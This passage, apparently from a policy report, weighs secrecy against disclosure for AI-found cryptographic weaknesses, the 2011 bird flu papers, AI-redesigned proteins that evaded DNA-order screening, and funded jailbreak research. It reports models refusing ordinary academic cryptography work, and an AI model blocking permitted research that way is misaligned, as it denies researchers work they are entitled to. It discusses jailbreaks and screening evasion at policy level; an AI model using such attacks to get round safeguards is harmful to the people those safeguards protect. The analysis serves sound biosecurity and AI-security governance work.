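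Pausing the research goes further than withholding the results, because a method that nobody has worked out can't leak. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that a pause solves this, since China could steal the models themselves and run them (*AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, 2026). He supports letting the government decide and would accept a pause if the consequences of a cryptographic break are bad enough, but he estimates that it would gain only between a few months and a year or two.

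On that estimate, a pause can't last until the official deadlines, so it would make sense only if the world replaced its encryption much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, which suggests that a determined company can do it quickly, though a hospital with old equipment may not be able to.

### The case for public testing

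Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote the warning that the two companies cited. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but not slower research. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If experts stop trying, the method looks just as safe, but people have less reason to trust it. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is standard among cryptographers.

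The government's own encryption designs have needed public scrutiny. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting officials obtain the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious weakness in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan.

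Goldwasser's position is closer to the NSA's than the public argument suggests. Neither she nor the companies want a working attack published immediately. They disagree with the reported pause because it would stop people from looking for attacks. A defense sponsor worried about jailbreaks faces the same choice between delaying a paper and canceling the experiment, and a delay harms defenders much less.

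Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". How soon depends on how far behind they are. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind, and estimated that Anthropic's pause had set it back nearly two months, which would be about two-thirds of the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the gap is closer to 12 months, in which case the pause used up about a sixth of it.

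More than one organization can find such weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI did so separately within a few months of each other, although they haven't revealed whether they found the same ones. By contrast, IBM and the NSA were able to keep an attack to themselves for sixteen years from 1974.

### Who gets to know

Giving the NSA a first look would let an agency that also breaks codes learn of every important weakness early. Its record gives cryptographers reason to worry. Castro describes how the agency influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating random numbers. NIST withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 suggested that the NSA had secretly weakened it. When the agency learns of a new weakness, it could report it at once or use it first. Soghoian thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies weigh that choice, already favors secrecy.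 He also asks whether the NSA knew about these weaknesses before the AI companies did, which nobody without access to classified information can answer.

According to Soghoian, the experts briefed by the companies or the government have promised to stay silent, and they risk losing access if they speak. One of Reuters' two sources added that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. A researcher who accepts a confidential briefing has much less room to protest than Davida had in 1978, when he could show his secrecy order to his chancellor and the newspapers.

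Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, is more worried about access to the models. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), he reports that leading models are refusing ordinary academic work that they would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that its new safeguards may block the design of new cryptography and related mathematics. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that startups and independent researchers won't get. He also expects young cryptographers to study in other countries. He argues that the NSA could gain the control over academic research that it failed to get in the 1970s.

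Most of that is a forecast, and a few refused requests aren't enough to confirm it. But the mechanism is new. In 1981 the NSA needed each author to agree to a review. If a few companies' models become necessary for serious work, those companies can restrict a whole field by changing a filter, and there would be no law or secrecy order to challenge in court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed on December 8 that some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, might be reserved for government bodies and national laboratories. The same approach would affect AI attack research, because many jailbreak researchers now use AI agents to build and test their attacks.

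### How funded jailbreak research differs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google found or pursued these weaknesses as private companies, using their own models. Directive 189 doesn't protect them because it covers only federally funded fundamental research, and they had apparently signed no grant that let the NSA stop them. If they paused, it was because an agency asked. After the government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June, an AI company has good reason to agree to such requests. A university with a DARPA grant has written terms to rely on, and a tenured professor can complain in public, as Davida did.

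Cryptographic weaknesses also last longer than most jailbreaks. An attack on an elliptic curve works on every device that uses that curve, for as long as anyone uses it. Most jailbreaks lose much of their effect when a developer releases a better-defended model, and even a very good one gives an attacker only the help that the model can provide. A cryptographic break could expose bank transfers, medical records and years of recorded messages at once. Most jailbreaks are far less serious, so a good argument for keeping such a break secret doesn't automatically hold for a jailbreak.

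Cryptographers also have a replacement for the weak methods. The two companies say that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Officials can therefore tell people what to do without explaining the attack, and the public can measure progress by counting the systems that have switched to the new standards. Users of a jailbroken model have no equivalent replacement that is known to resist jailbreaks. They can switch to a better-defended model, but someone may soon jailbreak that one too.

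This affects how long secrecy can reasonably last. As people replace the encryption they use today, there is less need to withhold attacks on it, although some need remains because the attacks could still decrypt recordings of old encrypted messages. No similar replacement is under way for open-weight models that can be jailbroken. A sponsor that waits until publishing a jailbreak is harmless could therefore wait forever, so an embargo on a jailbreak needs a fixed end date from the start.

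## Case history of dangerous biology papers

A 2011 dispute in biology resembles government-funded jailbreak research more closely than the secret weaknesses in encryption do. A US government agency had funded university scientists whose work produced a dangerous result, and the scientists wanted to publish it. Officials could ask them to leave out details but couldn't order them to.

### The bird flu papers

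H5N1, a bird flu virus, was devastating flocks at the time. It occasionally infected people, probably through contact with sick birds, but they didn't pass it to each other. Two teams wanted to know whether the virus could start spreading between people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had supported both projects.

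Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". People therefore knew that such a virus was possible before either paper came out, much as they learned of the attack on Tor from a conference program.

Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed both. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that the board had no legal authority to control publication or demand changes. In December it recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments.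 The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

The board reasoned that full publication would do more harm than good. Fouchier disagreed because he thought that misuse would be very difficult and that health officials needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses.

Experts disagreed about how deadly the natural H5N1 virus was. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that by January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, of which 340 (59%) were fatal. The virologist Peter Palese considered that rate too high because it left out infected people who never became ill enough to go to a hospital, while others defended it. There are similar disputes about the severity of jailbreaks.

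That month, the papers' lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. The pause lasted a year.

### No way to share the details

The board's chair said that the board didn't want to keep the information from people with a legitimate need to know. Its advice depended on a plan to give authorized researchers the full papers privately, but nobody had built a system for doing this.

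One reason is that the situation was new. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after scientists had submitted them to a journal. The government also hadn't used the time it had to prepare. In 2007, the board had proposed a framework for overseeing this type of research, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* says the proposal still had no official response in late 2011.

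Sharing the full papers only with selected readers would have required rules on who kept the papers, who chose the readers, and what happened to a reader who passed them on. Many of the people with the best reason to read them were health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating, such as Indonesia and Egypt. Some of these countries had supplied virus samples to international researchers and were unlikely to welcome an American committee deciding whether they could see the results. Flu experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up a system for restricted access quickly, and favored publishing the papers in full after a delay.

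Export law was another obstacle, because sending the withheld details to a colleague abroad could have required a license.

The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. Fouchier's new version made it clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died from it. The board voted to recommend publishing both papers in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12–6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

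This reversal is weaker evidence for openness than people sometimes claim. The manuscripts had changed since the members saw them in December, and the compromise they first recommended was no longer realistic. A third of those who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed full publication. If a vetted channel had existed, more members might have kept to their original advice.

Nobody is known to have misused either paper in the 14 years since. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the board was wrong to worry, because the board feared a very rare event with enormous consequences.

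### The Dutch export license

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials told Erasmus that sending the revised paper to *Science*, an American journal, would count as exporting sensitive technology. European Union export rules cover dangerous bird flu viruses and the knowledge needed to produce them. Fouchier at first said he would submit the paper without a license, but he then applied for one under protest. The government granted it on April 27, 2012.

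Erasmus went to court anyway to establish that it had never needed a license. The EU rules exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", defined as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not directed primarily at a practical goal. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It interpreted the research exemption narrowly, because a broad one would undermine rules against the spread of weapons, and found that the flu research had a practical aim. The public domain exemption didn't apply either, because the paper went beyond methods that were already public.

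Erasmus appealed, and in July 2015 the appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. The government had already granted the license, so Erasmus had nothing left to gain from the case, and the lower court shouldn't have decided it. The appeals court didn't say whether the exemption covered Fouchier's paper, so a European scientist with a similar paper still doesn't know whether the exemption applies.

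The uncertainty matters less for AI attacks, because the EU's control list doesn't seem to have an entry that covers an ordinary jailbreak. If the EU added one, the Haarlem court's interpretation would hurt researchers, because nearly every attack paper has a practical aim, which is why some of the best ones are useful to defenders. An American team can rely on its intention to publish, but a team with members in Rotterdam and Pittsburgh would have to satisfy both countries' rules. Fouchier was still waiting for the Dutch license after his American sponsor had accepted publication.

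### Controlling the money

The US government responded to the flu dispute mainly by changing which research it would fund. Many of its rules concern dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm.

| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research | Made agencies review unclassified proposals that involved 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
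| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | Set seven conditions for health department funding of certain bird flu experiments |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped money for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
| 2017 | Rules on potential pandemic pathogens | Let a department resume funding once it had a review process above the funding agency |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Extended review to many more pathogens and types of experiment |
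| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended funding for potentially dangerous experiments and called for a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Banned federal funding for seven kinds of outcome |

The 2012 policy left out classified research because the government already controlled the information from it. The 2017 rules covered classified work so that no department could avoid review by classifying a project. Only the health department set up the review process those rules required, so the Pentagon and every other department stayed under the 2014 pause.

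In about seven years, the health department reviewed just four proposals under the 2017 rules. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of the third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein finds this hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety professionals, who said in 63 of 361 responses that their institutions did research that might create pathogens covered by the rules. Either the respondents misunderstood the rules' definition or most of the research escaped review. Both problems are likely in AI if researchers have to decide for themselves whether an attack is dangerous enough to report.

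One of the health department's 2013 conditions for funding work on an enhanced flu virus was that nature could also have produced the virus. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never exist outside a laboratory, studying it protects people only against the laboratory's own mistakes. The 2017 rules kept a version of the principle by requiring that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, but the 2024 policy dropped it.

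That policy took effect on May 6, 2025, according to COGR. The day before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, research that gives an organism new or stronger properties). The order also required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

### The rules in late 2026

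The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on July 20. It drops the lists of pathogens and applies to any biological agent. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Scientists whose work could have such an outcome need a recommendation from a new independent review body before an agency may fund it. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern.

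A scientist who unexpectedly gets a forbidden result must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Scientists still classify their own proposals, so the review body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless, which is a sensible answer to the problem of the four reviews.

The government was supposed to set up the review body within 90 days (October 2026) and send universities guidance within 120 days (mid-November). It isn't clear whether the government met either deadline. Universities have until January 2027 to form their own review committees. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says that projects NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

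Scientists had mixed reactions to the new rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would make things less clear. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, warns in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), carried by the Chinese news site Huxiu, that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The same article reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the government should fund safer laboratories instead of banning the research.

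The policy covers papers in much less detail. It suggests that journals "consider" stricter review for manuscripts about potentially dangerous experiments, but it doesn't require this or let officials block a paper. It mainly affects publication earlier, through grant conditions. A scientist's plan for reducing risk can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript, or other limits on sharing information. The policy's definition of serious harm also "could include an information hazard", so reviewers could object to an experiment because of what the paper would reveal.

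In biology, it makes sense to review experiments before they are funded and papers only afterward. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory even if the scientists publish nothing, so a rule that covered only papers would miss much of the danger. It is also easier to refuse money for an experiment than to suppress a result that the scientists, their students and two journals already know about. The flu dispute was so difficult partly because officials first considered the question after the experiments were over.

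Purely computational research is mostly exempt from the White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents. The restrictions apply if a proposal includes making the agent or involves a country or institution of concern. The White House will have a group of agencies monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with a funding ban. A university looking for jailbreaks that get biology advice from a chatbot therefore doesn't need the new body's approval.

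### Proteins that slipped past the screeners

A computational study published in *Science* on October 2, 2025, shows that a team can build the private channel that was missing in 2012. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft was the lead author, and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, was the senior author.

Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which use software to check whether an order codes for something dangerous. The software mainly checks for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. Wittmann's team used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. The team generated more than 70,000 variants on computers and tested whether the screening software caught them.

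Before the repair, the tools often missed the variants, and one reportedly missed more than three-quarters of them. Afterward, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that were most likely to still work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all the variants and the second only the likeliest ones, but the repair clearly helped a lot. The team didn't make any of the dangerous proteins, so "likely to work" is a computer prediction.

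The team treated the weakness much as security researchers treat a software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work, starting in late 2023, with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers. Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, says that four commercial DNA companies helped test the software and develop the repairs. The team told the public only after the repairs were widely in use. Microsoft Research dates the first public version of the work to December 2024, ten months before the *Science* paper.

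The team then had to decide what to publish, and the people it consulted disagreed. Some wanted everything public so that others could repeat the work, and some wanted the team to hold more back. The result was a form of tiered access. *Science* published the main findings, and the team gave the hazardous data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The arrangement works like this:

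- An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
- An approved applicant signs an agreement, including a promise of confidentiality, and gets material from the appropriate tier. The tiers range from low-risk summaries to the complete software.
- IBBIS can release material from the restricted tiers when the danger passes, and another trusted organization takes over if IBBIS closes.

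Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the tiered-access program permanently. Microsoft believes the program marked the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

It is harder to say whether the program works well, because neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published how many people have applied, how many the committee has admitted, or how long it takes to decide. If the committee had admitted 50 scientists and three of them had found mistakes in the study, that would be strong support for tiered access, but if it had admitted only two, the arrangement would be closer to secrecy. IBBIS could publish these figures every year without revealing anything hazardous.

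The best evidence about the burden of managing access comes from *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. One of the report's case studies is an unnamed small international organization, very probably IBBIS, that holds disguised sequences and records of which ones the screening software missed. The organization was still working out its tiers and agreements when NTI interviewed it. It had already used a lot of staff time and expected to spend more on checking each applicant and possibly on lawyers, partly because of export controls. It wanted standard agreements and better guidance on which applicants to trust with which material.

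An American national laboratory described in the same report had none of these difficulties because it already had the computers, lawyers and security staff. But interviewees warned that foreign scientists might have trouble using a platform run by the US government. One said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts.

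### What AI researchers can borrow

Early review would suit AI attack research, especially in a program like AI Forge, where a council already approves every project. The council could ask each team which kinds of attack it expects to find, whom it would warn, and who would decide what to publish. There would be no results to suppress yet, and a university that disliked the answers could still decline the money.

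Reviewers can't predict every result early in a project. Some biologists object to rules about results that a scientist can "reasonably anticipate", because they do experiments to learn what they can't anticipate. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on predictions. The objection is stronger for AI, because a team that tests prompts against a chatbot can guess that it will find jailbreaks but can't predict whether one of them will be trivial or universal. The project therefore needs another review when the team has a result.

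Such a review needn't be slow or hostile. *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus* reports on a bird flu virus from Wisconsin cattle, studied at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A university committee reviewed the grant under the 2024 policy, and the university's contact for dual-use research later reviewed the manuscript. Both concluded that the work didn't meet the definition of dangerous research. A computer science department could review an attack paper in a similar way in a few days.

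The "No Blue Sky" principle also has a rough equivalent in AI research. If nobody else is likely to discover an attack and nobody can fix the flaw it exploits, a team that develops it has mostly created a new danger. This is a reason to be careful about expensive attacks on open-weight models, even before running the experiments. The reason is weaker than in biology because a jailbreak can't escape and infect anyone, and other people are always searching for attacks.

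Vetted access carries over best to AI research when readers couldn't easily recreate the hazardous part, as with the records IBBIS holds. Anyone skilled enough can run the open protein design tools, but they can't learn which variants a company's screening software missed without access to that software. The AI equivalent is a list of the behaviors that a monitor for AI agents misses, or the results of tests on a military system. Restricting the code for a simple jailbreak protects much less.

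AI companies have some experience checking applicants. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI lets selected institutions use a less restricted version of its services after reviewing their safety and security controls. A similar list of approved institutions could save a custodian of attack code much of the work of checking applicants. It would leave out independent researchers, who find many jailbreaks, so the custodian would need another way to check them.

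The choice of custodian matters more when the sponsor is a defense agency. DARPA or a national laboratory could afford to run the program, but foreign researchers would have reason to stay away, and some Americans might not want the Pentagon to know what they were studying. A nonprofit with an endowment would avoid most of these problems. The independent clearinghouse that FAR.AI's researchers have proposed for jailbreaks would too, as long as the sponsor couldn't choose who got access. The sponsor could pay for the custodian through the original grant, and the cost would be small compared with a budget of $1.5 million per project.

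The custodian would also need to review its AI material more often than IBBIS does. A disguised toxin may remain hazardous for decades, but an exact jailbreak prompt may stop working on the leading models within months, after which there is little reason to make a student apply for it.

The physical barriers to misusing biology papers mostly don't apply to AI jailbreak research. The full flu papers helped only people who had, or could get, the high-containment laboratory, live animals, trained staff and months of work needed to repeat the experiments. An AI agent can rebuild a typical published jailbreak in about half an hour, and the person running it needs only a laptop. Fouchier's argument that misuse would be very difficult was therefore reasonable for his paper, but it would be a poor defense of most jailbreak papers.

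The main exception is a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons. Someone who uses it still has to do the laboratory work, and may have to buy DNA from a company that screens orders. These barriers make a catastrophe less likely, though a good AI adviser could help overcome some of them.

Controlling funding would also work less well for AI than for pathogen research. Much of the most dangerous pathogen research needs expensive laboratories, and governments pay for a lot of it, so a funding ban stops many of the experiments. Hobbyists, criminals and companies look for jailbreaks without grants. If DARPA stopped paying universities to find them, fewer attacks would appear in the open literature and fewer researchers would have a sponsor who could require them to warn developers, but the others would keep looking.
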